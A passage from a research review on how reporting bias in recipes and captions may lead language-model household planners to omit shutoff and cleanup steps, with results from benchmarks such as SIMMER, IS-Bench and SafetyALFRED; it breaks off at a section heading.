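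In another of their comparisons, "was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time", probably because being late causes trouble and being on time seldom needs a comment. Similarly, people may mention leaving a hob on more readily than turning it off.

Yet a complaint about lateness also shows that people are supposed to be on time. Gordon and Van Durme suggested looking for sentences that imply a norm in this way. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that people use money to buy things. By the same reasoning, "she went to bed with the hob still on" implies that the hob should have been off. Gordon and Van Durme also thought that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising, which fits the prediction that writers state dangerous steps.

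The language models tested in 2020 seemed to make the distortion worse. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to various actions with estimates of how often people do them in a lifetime. The models gave some probability to actions that people rarely write about, and they were more accurate than the word counts for blinking and eating. But they exaggerated rare events such as dying so much that their scores were less accurate overall than the counts.

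Shwartz and Choi also gave models the text "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," to complete. One model continued sensibly with water running in a steady stream. A small version of GPT-2 wrote that "the fire broke out". The test covered only what happens when someone turns on a faucet, not whether they should turn it off afterwards.

When Shwartz and Choi used sentences about failed expectations to help these models choose the more likely outcome of an event, accuracy usually fell because the models handled negation badly. One model treated it as plausible that a cook had run out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. Such a model would probably not have learned much from a story about someone failing to turn off a hob.

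### Larger models and typical colours

Researchers then studied colour, where they could easily learn what is normal by asking people. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had online workers rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with Google's collection of word sequences from books, in which "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

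Their counts also confirm that writers leave out predictable information. A colour word came directly before the names of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts and cars, 20.3% of the time, but before the names of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, only 5.6% of the time. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for household steps.

For objects with one typical colour, the colour mentioned most often in books was correct 43.9% of the time. The best text-only model that Paik and colleagues tested reached 42.9%, and the models' answers generally matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgements. Models that had also learned from images were less affected. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to shape, material and size. They found that larger models did no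 better than smaller ones and concluded that the data was the key factor.

Results from much larger models soon contradicted that conclusion for colour. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave these models Paik and colleagues' test, prompting each with five worked examples. The table shows how often the models chose the right colour for objects that have only one. The sizes given for GPT-3 are outside estimates.

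| Model | Size (billion parameters) | Right colour |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent colour in books | | 43.9% |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 | 80.8% |

As PaLM grew, its answers agreed more with people's judgements and slightly less with the word counts. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors by the largest PaLM and judged only one answer clearly wrong, that a picnic basket is red.

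Liu and colleagues cautioned that they didn't have the models' training text and had counted only colours written directly next to the object. A large model could have learned the colour of a banana from a longer passage that such counts miss. They also thought it too early to generalise from colour to other visual knowledge.

For a household planner, the wording of the test matters as much as the size of the model. The prompt began "It is known that most", followed by the object, and the model had to supply the object's colour. This is like asking a model whether people turn off the hob after cooking. A model can answer that most bananas are yellow and still write a story in which someone peels a banana without mentioning its colour. Leaving out the colour is good writing in a story, but a robot would leave the hob on if its plan left out the step of turning it off.

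The worked examples also raised the largest PaLM's accuracy at choosing the right colour from 53.0% to 80.8%. Five examples are unlikely to have taught it the colours of nearly 200 other objects, so they probably showed it what kind of answer to give. A robot's prompt might similarly draw out knowledge about shutoff steps that the model would not use when writing a recipe.

Knowledge of events seems less reliable. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, gave five models pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. The models assigned a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher", and averaged 96% accuracy on pairs like these. They averaged only 78% on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored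 the nanny", where people scored 95%.

Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one possible explanation. Text hardly ever describes impossible events, but it describes unusual ones disproportionately often, so a model could come to treat unusual events as ordinary. Leaving the hob on after cooking dinner is unusual but possible, so it belongs with the pairs that the models found harder. These results may not fully apply to planners, because the models tested date from 2018 to 2023 and were trained only to predict text, while a planner's model has usually had further training on requests.

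### What captions leave out

Some household planners, such as Pyo and colleagues', receive camera images as well as text, and the models behind them learn partly from captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) asked what people omit when they caption a picture. Drawing on Grice and the speech act model, they expected captions to leave out objects' relative positions, how many there are, what is absent, and what came before or will come after. Someone captioning a photograph of a cat and a dog has little reason to write that the cat is on the left or that there are no parrots.

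They searched captions for words such as "under", "three", "not" and "before", then read samples to remove false matches such as "jeans under $25". They also tested models on images with several possible captions, only one of which was correct. The CLIP models in the table match images to captions. They are five sizes of an open version trained only on LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web. The last column gives results for OpenAI's o1 for comparison. People scored 100% on all four tests.

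| Omitted information | Share of LAION captions that include it | CLIP, five sizes | Random guessing | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% | 97.6% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11.1% | 88.2% |
| Absence | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% | 64.7% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% | 97.0% |

CLIP did best on numbers, which captions mention most often, although the counting images came from LAION. It did worse than guessing on absence. The models had to choose between captions such as "a photo of a car that is not red", and three of the four colours or other attributes named were present in the image. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP ignored "not", which leads a model to favour captions that name something present and so nearly always choose wrongly.

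A comparison of 32 versions of CLIP, which differed in size, number of captions and length of training, tested whether scale would help. Counting improved with scale, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Performance on absence improved very slightly, and performance on position and on before and after didn't improve at all. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall either, so the omissions are not specific to English speakers.

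The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. OpenAI's o1 scored close to people on two of the four tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.4% on position and 92.3% on counting, though only 42.0% on absence. Because the companies don't publish their training data, outsiders can't tell whether these models improved through size, better captions or something else. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge that their scaling trends might not continue at much larger sizes.

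Their results can be reconciled with Liu and colleagues' finding that large models learned typical colours. Kamath and colleagues point out that colour words are common in captions, with "black" appearing in 3.2% of LAION. Colours also transfer easily between objects, since black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour, but "before a game" and "before an exam" look completely different, so a model has to learn them more or less separately.

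Shutoff steps probably fall somewhere in between. "Switch off" means much the same for a lamp, an oven and a television, so a model that has read about one has less to learn about the others. Knowing when to switch something off is harder. A cook can turn off the hob once the pasta is soft, unless there is a sauce to finish, and the model has to include the step at that point even when the recipe never mentions it.

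### Asking for the missing information

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether people would supply the missing information if asked. They gave online workers the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing caption collections. The COCO instructions didn't ask for any of the four kinds of information, while those for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for the number of objects and their positions. Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth set, which asked for all four kinds. The table shows how many of the 100 captions included each kind.

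| Information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People could describe what was absent or what might happen next, but they mostly left it out because nobody had asked. Asking for one kind of information did little to elicit the others. Even when workers had to write at least 50 words for each of 50 photographs, none of the captions mentioned absence or what came before or after, though half gave a number and a fifth gave a position.

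This suggests that asking for more detailed recipes would not reliably produce "switch off the hob", since the writers might just say more about the onions. The sample *VirtualHome* program for watching television, which was meant to be complete, likewise never turned the set off. Anyone who wants a collection of instructions to include shutoff steps probably has to ask for them explicitly.

Asking a language model to write the missing text doesn't avoid this problem. Much of LLaVA-1.5's training text came from GPT-4, and Kamath and colleagues found that GPT-4 also left out information its instructions hadn't requested. Even when the instructions asked for numbers and positions, many of those it gave were wrong. A model that has learned from ordinary recipes might likewise need an explicit instruction before it adds a step for turning off the hob, and someone would still have to check that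 it had put the step in the right place.

Kamath and colleagues ran a small test, using counting, of whether a model learns from such information once it is collected. They trained one copy of LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that their own instructions had produced. They trained another copy on the same number of examples, of which only 6.9% involved counting. The copy trained on more counting scored 54.4% on the counting test, and the other scored 50.7%.

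The 3.7-point difference is modest, about 19 of the 507 test images. Kamath and colleagues also took the extra examples from an existing set of counting questions, not from the captions that people had written for the study. Counting questions give a model more direct practice than a caption that happens to mention three light bulbs. A fuller test would require training a model from the start on a large collection of captions written to their instructions, which they say was beyond their resources.

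None of these studies trained a model on household instructions with the missing steps restored. A researcher could take a large set of recipes and add "switch off the hob" wherever that step is missing. One model would learn from the original recipes and a second, otherwise identical, from the restored ones. A third could learn from recipes with the same number of harmless lines added, to control for the effect of adding any text. All three would then get the same request for pasta and the same list of robot actions.

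If only the model trained on restored recipes switched off the hob reliably, that would be good evidence that omissions in recipes cause omissions in plans. If all three models did equally well, the robot's prompt or other training text would seem to make up for the steps missing from recipes. Without such a comparison, the causal claim rests on analogy with colours and captions. The analogy is imperfect because a caption leaves out what is visible in the picture or isn't worth mentioning, while a recipe leaves out a step the reader has to take.

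### Tests of what requests imply

A model that has learned very little about hobs from recipes might still infer what a request requires from what the person wants. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on implicatures in conversation. Someone who asks "Are you coming to the party?" and hears "I have to work" can infer that the answer is no. Ruis and colleagues built a yes-or-no test from exchanges of this kind in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022).

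Models trained only to predict text did significantly worse than people on Ruis and colleagues' test, and so did models with extra training on conversation. Models with extra training on a wide variety of instructions did best. Larger text-only models improved in some cases, but the researchers estimated that the best of them would need at least five times as many parameters to catch up with the instruction-trained models. This supports the idea that training after the text-prediction stage can change how a model handles requests.

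Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave newer models the same kind of test, along with other tests in English and Mandarin Chinese. In one set, a speaker makes a request indirectly, much as "The kitchen is a bit warm" can be a request to open a window. In two others, a speaker implies something by breaking one of Grice's maxims, either in a short scenario written for the test or in dialogue from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. The table gives the English results for four of the eight models.

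| Model | Indirect requests | Yes-or-no replies | Broken maxims, short scenarios | Broken maxims, television dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.7% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.3% | 65.8% | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 64.9% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.0% | 75.1% | 51.7% | 43.3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The models recognised most of the indirect requests, which is encouraging for robots that need to act on remarks such as "the kitchen is warm". They did worse on longer dialogue, where they were also more likely than people to take a remark literally. Size was a poor guide to performance across model families, since the small Qwen beat a Llama with many times its parameters on the yes-or-no replies.

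These scores may understate what the models can do. Cao and colleagues turned off the models' built-in step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum so that it wouldn't interfere with their comparison of prompts. The television test set has only 60 items in each language, divided among three kinds of inference, so small differences there mean little.

A good score on implicature tests doesn't show that a model would switch off the hob. Each test item contains a remark that needs interpreting and lists the right interpretation among the answers, whereas a planner told to "make some pasta" gets no odd remark and no choice between leaving the hob on and turning it off. If the duty to turn off the hob doesn't depend on what anyone says, a model could learn it from fire-safety advice even if it failed every implicature test.

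Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, come closer to testing the gap between having knowledge and using it. They kept a question's wording the same and changed the situation around it. For instance, "Is the hob still on?" could be a request to turn it off after dinner or a question from someone who hopes to reheat the sauce. Arai and Ren found that leading models could, with guidance, write believable situations for a given meaning, but often missed the intended meaning when they had to work it out. A planner has to work out the intended meaning too, because a person's request comes without an explanation of what it implies.

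A household robot also has to notice when a speaker withdraws an implied request, as in "Serve the pasta and leave the hob on for the sauce". *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on both recognising and cancelling implicatures, so it is closer to what the robot needs than a test of recognition alone.

### When people state too much or too little

People who hear that John "paid the cashier!" suspect that he doesn't always pay. According to *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026), researchers found in 2024 that large language models failed to draw such conclusions and had particular trouble with the norm that speakers avoid saying what everyone would assume. Current models are much newer, so the result may be out of date.

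A model might do better if asked about redundancy directly. *Hey, guess what* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether a statement is awkward because it gives unnecessary information, such as mentioning feet when someone puts on shoes. But noticing an unnecessary word is easier than inferring from it that John is unreliable.

If a model doesn't react to redundancy, a user can add "switch off the hob" to a robot's instructions with little downside, and the instructions become clearer. The same weakness is a disadvantage when the model learns from recipes, because a reader who knows that writers skip the obvious can take a missing step to be routine, while a model without that norm may take it to be rare.

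Users can also leave out requirements that no remark implies. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for prompts in general. A simple test for a household robot would be to ask it for pasta twice, once in the usual way and once adding "and leave everything switched off". If the robot switches off the hob only after the second request, it can carry out the step and its planner can follow an instruction to include it. The first plan therefore failed because the planner didn't include the step without being told.

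## Tests of language-model planners on shutoff and cleanup steps

In *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested several language-model planners on everyday tasks in two home simulators. One planner cooked some food and left the stove on, and others took food out of the fridge without closing the door.

Huang, Ding and colleagues collected realistic failures from which to generate a larger set of 2,027 hazardous tasks. They expected that people who take steps such as closing the fridge for granted would be unlikely to imagine a planner getting them wrong, so they did not ask people to think up examples.

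They define a plan as safe if every action is safe when the robot takes it and the home is safe after the last action. A plan that leaves the hob on can meet the first condition, since lighting a burner to cook is safe, but fail the second.

### Checking the kitchen after the plan

Lu and colleagues built *SIMMER* to make that final check. It simulates a kitchen in software, without pictures or a moving robot. The program stores the state of 262 objects, such as whether the stove is on, and updates it after each of 77 possible actions. Lu and colleagues took the actions and objects from cooking instructions on wikiHow and Instructables, and chose 100 dishes, from yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes.

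In the basic test, a language model receives the name of the task and a full description of the kitchen, and writes the whole plan at once. The prompt includes instructions to keep track of what the model is holding and which containers are open, but none about safety or turning anything off. This makes the test close to an ordinary request for a robot to make dinner.

The program then carries out the plan line by line and records two kinds of failure. An immediate failure is an action that cannot work, such as grabbing an egg while holding a bowl. A latent failure doesn't block any action when it occurs. To find latent failures, the program inspects the kitchen after the last action for food that is contaminated, raw or unwashed, and for appliances that are still on. The published procedure doesn't check for open doors, although Lu and colleagues mention an open fridge among the things planners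 neglect.

Six models were tested in March 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a faultless plan for only 17 of the 100 dishes. Most plans contained an immediate failure, often because they required the robot to hold more than one object at once. Latent failures appeared in 29 to 56 of each model's 100 plans.

Lu and colleagues sorted the latent failures by cause. The most common was losing track of contamination, as when a robot slices raw chicken and then chops salad on the same unwashed board. Another was ignoring an unstated precondition, such as washing dirty eggshells. The third, which they call post-goal neglect, covers steps such as turning off the oven. Two people classified the failures independently and agreed well (a kappa of 0.716, where 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed mostly about whether a failure involved contamination or an ignored precondition, so post-goal neglect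 seems to have been easy to recognise.

The name "post-goal neglect" is slightly misleading, though, because "serve" has to come last, so the planner must turn off the stove before it reaches the goal. GPT-5.4 left the stove on in its first plan for a dish with bacon and egg, but under a more demanding prompt it turned the stove off at step 52 and then served. The rule may still make the omission more likely, because the planner can't check the kitchen after serving. It also means that *SIMMER* can't show whether planners would clean up after the meal.

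### How many of the failures are appliances left on

A plan can have a latent failure without leaving anything switched on, so the 29 to 56% is not the share of plans that leave an appliance on. The published counts do allow an upper limit. Lu and colleagues separate out irreversible failures, such as contaminated salad. They describe post-goal neglect as reversible in principle, since someone can still turn the oven off. If their counts follow that description, every appliance left on is among the reversible failures, and the upper limit is the number of latent failures minus the number of irreversible ones.

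The last two columns of the table show the result of that subtraction. The "review" column is for a second test, in which the model wrote a draft and then revised it with a checklist, which included checking that all heat sources and the water were off at the end.

| Model | Plans with a latent failure | Latent failures per plan | Reversible ones per plan | Reversible ones per plan after review |
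|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 1.66 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46% | 1.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.6 left at most three appliances on in 100 plans, although nobody had asked it to turn anything off. GPT-5.4 may have left as many as 56 on. These figures are upper limits because the reversible failures they count may also include some unwashed or undercooked food.

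The checklist almost eliminated these failures in all six models. It did far less for irreversible failures, which stayed at 1.35 or more per plan for DeepSeek and Qwen, even though it asked about washing hands after touching raw meat. These models can apparently include a step to turn off an appliance once reminded. Tracking which surfaces the chicken has touched is harder, and a reminder doesn't enable a weaker model to do it.

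### Duties before and after an action

In *SIMMER*, the model writes the whole plan before any step is carried out. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different Lu from *SIMMER*'s first author) tests planners that choose one action at a time and see the results. It uses 161 household scenarios in a realistic physics simulator. Before each step, the model receives new pictures of the room and a list of everything it has done so far.

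The scenarios contain 388 safety risks, and for each one, an action triggers a duty. About a quarter of the duties apply before the action, such as moving a bottle of oil off the stove before turning on the burner. The rest apply afterwards, and many of these are shutoff or cleanup steps.

| What the robot does | What it should do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Turns on a burner or an appliance | Turn it off after use |
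| Turns on the tap at the sink | Turn it off after use |
| Opens a cabinet | Close it after taking things out |
| Opens the fridge | Close the door |
| Wipes something with a cleaning tool | Store the tool away from walkways |

Lu, Chen and colleagues score the plans by safety recall:

safety recall = duties triggered and met / duties triggered

If a robot opens the fridge, lights a burner, turns the burner off and leaves the fridge open, it has met one of the two duties it triggered, so its safety recall is 50%. If it had never opened the fridge, the score would be 100%. Safety recall counts only duties that arose, and it doesn't measure whether the robot finished the task.

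The planners received three levels of safety reminder. The weakest was a general request to consider safety hazards. At the middle level, the model listed possible hazards, then planned with that list available. The strongest reminder stated every duty in the scenario, such as making sure the stove is off. The table gives safety recall for duties before an action, then for duties after one.

| Model | General reminder | Own list of hazards | Every duty stated |
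|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7% / 81.5% | 44.8% / 79.4% | 94.1% / 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% / 90.5% | 62.9% / 84.9% | 100% / 89.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5% / 82.4% | 51.7% / 82.7% | 91.2% / 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9% / 66.2% | 32.4% / 82.0% | 87.9% / 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 19.4% / 53.2% | 52.7% / 73.3% | 89.8% / 80.0% |

With only the general reminder, every model did much better on the later duties. Lu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can work these out from its own list of past actions. If the list includes turning on the stove but not turning it off, the stove must be on. The bottle of oil doesn't appear in such a list, so the model has to notice it in a picture. In their other tests, an accurate written description of the starting scene improved recall for the earlier duties more than for the later ones, which fits this idea.

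Stating every duty changed the results for earlier duties much more than for later ones. GPT-4o's recall for later duties rose by 8.5 percentage points, which might be chance. GPT-4o's published success rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which is consistent with 80 scenarios rather than 161. If about 80 later duties came up at each level, the margin of error on the rise would be around 11 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen, which had started lower, each gained more than 20 points.

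All four commercial models in the table completed between 86% and 90% of the later duties. They missed roughly one duty in ten even after someone had spelled it out, so those misses can't be failures to infer an unstated step. Some may come from the prompt, which tells the model to reply "done" as soon as its past actions have completed the task. A planner that followed this literally would heat the soup and stop with the burner still on.

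At the middle level, where GPT-4o had to list hazards first, it completed only 53.8% of the tasks, compared with 81.3% with the general reminder. Its recall for later duties did not improve either, which is surprising because the instructions for making the list gave turning off power or gas as an example of what to consider. The extra reasoning seems to have interfered with the model's performance on the tasks.

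None of these levels tests what a planner does when someone just asks for dinner. Even the weakest reminder is an instruction to put special emphasis on safety, which someone at home is unlikely to add to such a request. Every prompt also lists "toggle off" among the robot's skills. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute figures are weak evidence of how newer ones perform.

*IS-Bench* covers cleanup only partly. It includes duties to put away cleaning tools, perishable food and chemicals, because leaving them out can hurt somebody, but its list of principles does not include washing the pot. Its results also combine all the later duties, so readers can't tell from a planner's score whether it reliably turns off taps but never puts away a mop.

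### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

One benchmark finds that GPT-4o meets 81.5% of its later duties, and the other finds latent failures in up to 56% of plans by newer models. Part of the gap is arithmetic. Suppose that a dinner involves turning off a tap, shutting a fridge and turning off a hob, and that the planner does each of these 81.5% of the time. If the three are independent:

0.815 × 0.815 × 0.815 ≈ 0.54

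So a planner with a respectable score per duty would still leave everything off and shut after only 54% of such dinners. That share would be higher if the planner tended to get all the duties in a dinner right or all of them wrong.

The benchmarks also count different things as failures. Most of the latent failures in *SIMMER* involve contamination, which a robot avoids by washing something before the next action. In *IS-Bench*, that washing would count as a duty before an action, and GPT-4o's recall for those duties was only 16.7%. Both studies therefore find that planners are weak at noticing what has to happen before a risky step.

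On shutoff steps alone, the results may be fairly close. GPT-5.4 left up to 0.56 appliances on per plan. Lu and colleagues don't report how many appliances each plan used, but if the average were two, GPT-5.4 would have turned off at least 72% of them, somewhat below GPT-4o's 81.5%. But GPT-4o had a safety reminder, shorter tasks and a chance to reconsider after every action. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.6 would have turned off at least 98% without any of that help.

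### Missing steps that block the plan

Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, gave 13 models about 400 household tasks with a hidden hazard, such as toasting a sandwich that is still in a flammable wrapper. The safe plan includes a step that deals with the hazard. A program executed each model's plan and gave it a single label, either success or one type of error.

The most common error among the larger models was a missing step, which caused 34% of the plans by OpenAI's o1 and 33.25% of those by GPT-4o to fail. The best model, o1, succeeded in only 44.75% of the tasks.

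The program reports a missing step when an action can't go ahead because an earlier step was skipped. Leaving the wrapper on the sandwich can produce this error, because the program blocks the toasting. An omitted shutoff step usually blocks nothing, so these errors shouldn't be read as hobs left on. The omission would appear only in the final comparison with the intended safe outcome, and only if that outcome said the hob should be off. In total, 4.75% of o1's plans and 4.5% of GPT-4o's failed this comparison. But a plan that had already failed for another reason isn't counted among these failures, so the percentages don't give a rate for omitted shutoff steps either.

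In a test closer to the question of what a request includes, Son and colleagues gave the models an instruction and the starting scene and asked them to predict how things should be at the end. GPT-4o predicted 86.8% of the required relations between objects, such as one thing being on top of another, but only 74.2% of the required states of single objects. For o1 the figures were 93.8% and 70.6%. "The hob is off" is a state of a single object, the type both models left out more often. If a planner leaves this condition out of its goal, nothing in the goal requires it to turn the hob off.

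All 13 models accepted every one of these tasks as safe to attempt. The larger models could also recognise openly dangerous commands, and most of them refused more than 90% of those. Refusing a dangerous command, such as cutting a live cable, evidently takes a different skill from remembering an unstated step, such as dealing with the sandwich wrapper.

### Naming a hazard and dealing with it

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether a model can name a hazard and whether it acts to correct it. The hazards were added to simulated kitchens and included a burner left on, an open fridge and an open cabinet. In one test, the model said whether anything was dangerous in a scene from another robot's task. In the other, the same model controlled the robot and had to correct the hazard immediately, before continuing with the chore.

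The table gives the percentage of hazards that each model named and then the percentage that it corrected. In these runs the models received a written description of the scene as well as the picture.

| Hazard | Qwen 3 VL 32B | Gemini 1.5 ER | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove burner on | 99.5 / 71.2 | 99.1 / 98.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Fridge open | 9.5 / 15.1 | 90.3 / 99.2 | 100 / 91.7 |
| Cabinet open | 16.0 / 4.7 | 59.6 / 16.9 | 76.5 / 11.8 |
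| Average of all six hazards | 57.2 / 19.7 | 77.9 / 45.7 | 92.5 / 60.1 |

The averages show a large gap between naming hazards and correcting them, and Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that asking a planner about hazards is a poor substitute for watching what it does. Some shutoff steps depart from the average. The two Gemini models turned off nearly every burner and shut nearly every fridge, but they left most of the cabinets open, although they had often recognised an open cabinet as a danger.

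The scoring may explain some of that. To get credit, a model had to choose the right action at once and label its purpose as removing a hazard. A robot that took out a mug, put it down and then closed the cabinet would have failed. So would one that closed the cabinet immediately but described this as part of fetching the mug. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 100 examples because of the cost. Its percentages for cabinets are consistent with 17 examples, with the hazard named in 13 and corrected in 2.

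Given only pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the open fridge as a hazard only half the time but closed it every time. It named every lit burner as a hazard but turned off only 29.4% of them. Perhaps closing the fridge is part of the model's routine for fetching food and doesn't depend on recognizing a hazard. A burner that was on before the robot started isn't part of such a routine, so the planner has to notice it and then decide that the robot should turn it off.

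That decision is the step from assuming that something should happen to treating it as one's own duty. In the naming test, the model judged another robot's work from the outside, so it could point out a lit burner without having to act. The planning test made the duty fairly explicit, because the prompt offered "remove hazard" as a possible aim and included an example of a robot removing a different hazard. Many models still carried on with the chore, and most of their wrong actions were sensible next steps towards its goal.

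Torres-Fonseca and colleagues split the work between two copies of the same model. One copy looked for hazards, and the other planned with those findings in its prompt. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, the share of metal objects removed from the microwave rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, but the share of burners turned off fell from 71.2% to 43.7%, and the result for open fridges stayed at 15.1%. The fridge result is easy to understand, since the model named only one open fridge in ten, which left little to add to the planner's prompt. The drop for burners is harder to explain, because the model named almost all of them when asked.

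For every result in this study, the researchers gave the model a correct history of actions at each step, so that an early mistake couldn't keep it from reaching the hazard. No model carried out a whole chore by itself. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues therefore regard their results as a best case and expect the gap to be wider in real homes.

### What could explain the omissions

One possible cause is that planners copy the omissions in their training text, and the results above offer slight evidence for this. When Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with ProgPrompt, a method in which the model writes its plan as a computer program, reversible latent failures fell from 0.56 per plan to 0.06, as one would expect if programs pair "on" with "off" more reliably than recipes do. The planners in *IS-Bench*, which did well on shutoff steps, also wrote their actions in the style of program code.

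But ProgPrompt differs from the basic prompt in more than style, and any example programs it includes could have shown the model a shutoff step. It also raised contamination and other irreversible failures from 0.55 to 1.77 per plan. So the small number of reversible failures doesn't mean GPT-5.4 was planning more carefully.

The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is hard to explain by training text alone. Both companies presumably trained on many of the same recipes, yet one model left up to 0.56 appliances on per plan and the other at most 0.03. Later training on requests and rated answers could account for the difference. Huang, Ding and colleagues show that further training can make planners safer. They trained models on pairs of plans, one safe and one unsafe, and gave less weight to the opening actions that both plans shared so that the models would learn from the point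 where the plans diverged. They report safety 8.55% to 15.22% better than planners based on GPT-4, with no loss of task success.

That success doesn't show what originally caused the problem, because extra training could correct it whatever the cause. The safe examples also came from *VirtualHome*'s human-written programs, some of which have steps missing. Unless the researchers filtered those programs out, the training may have taught some omissions as well as safe behavior.

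Another explanation is that planners don't plan past the goal, much as people make post-completion errors. This could explain a hob left on, since the cook can turn it off at the end. It doesn't explain the cabinets in *SafetyALFRED*, which the robots left open with most of the chore still to do. A broader explanation that covers both cases is that planners choose actions that bring them closer to the goal, which closing a cabinet or turning off a hob never does. If so, planners should do better on shutoff steps that serve the goal, such as closing a microwave door, since the microwave won't start with it open.

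Or the planner may have failed to keep track of the hob, so that by line 50 of a plan it no longer accounted for a burner it lit on line 20. Lu and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone else covered here. In their most effective prompt, they told the model to imagine the result of each step before writing it down. The prompt combined state tracking (working out what the robot was holding, what was open and what was on) with safety checks (looking for hazards), and they also tested each separately on GPT-5.4. The figures are failures per plan, and the last column is again latent failures minus irreversible ones.

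| Prompt | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Reversible latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| State tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Safety checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

State tracking alone greatly reduced the immediate failures, so the model was following the state of the kitchen better. Latent failures stayed the same, and the reversible ones, which include appliances left on, rose slightly. A planner can evidently track that the hob is on and still not turn it off. Safety checks halved the latent failures, though they hardly improved the tracking.

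Adding tracking to the safety checks cut reversible failures from 0.23 to 0.04 per plan. This makes sense, because a model that checks for danger at the end still needs a record of which burners it lit. Tracking seems to help only once something has prompted the model to check.

With a method called ReAct, GPT-5.4 received the result of each step from the simulator before choosing the next. Immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose to 1.98. By subtraction, 1.22 of those were reversible, more than twice as many as with the basic prompt. Lu and colleagues point out that the simulator reports no error when a hob is left on, and that the extra actions a planner takes to correct its other mistakes create new chances for something to go wrong. Many real robots also replan after each step, and a robot that learns only from failed actions gets no warning that the hob is still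 on.

The comparison between the basic test and the combined prompt isn't entirely fair, because GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort in the basic test and high effort with the combined prompt. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. The review checklist is better evidence. It removed all of GPT-5.4's reversible failures, and the published settings list no increase in reasoning effort for that test, although writing a second draft also takes extra effort.

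The results weigh most against poor state tracking as the main reason planners leave hobs on. They don't show whether the main reason is the training text or the planners' focus on the goal. A checklist item about whether the heat is off adds the step that recipes omit and also makes the model consider more than serving the food. Either effect could produce the improvement. Focus on the goal is a slightly better explanation because it also accounts for the cabinet results and for the planners that ignored hazards they could name. But a model could have learned to prefer goal-directed steps from texts that mention little else, in which case the two explanations partly overlap.

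### An experiment that could separate them

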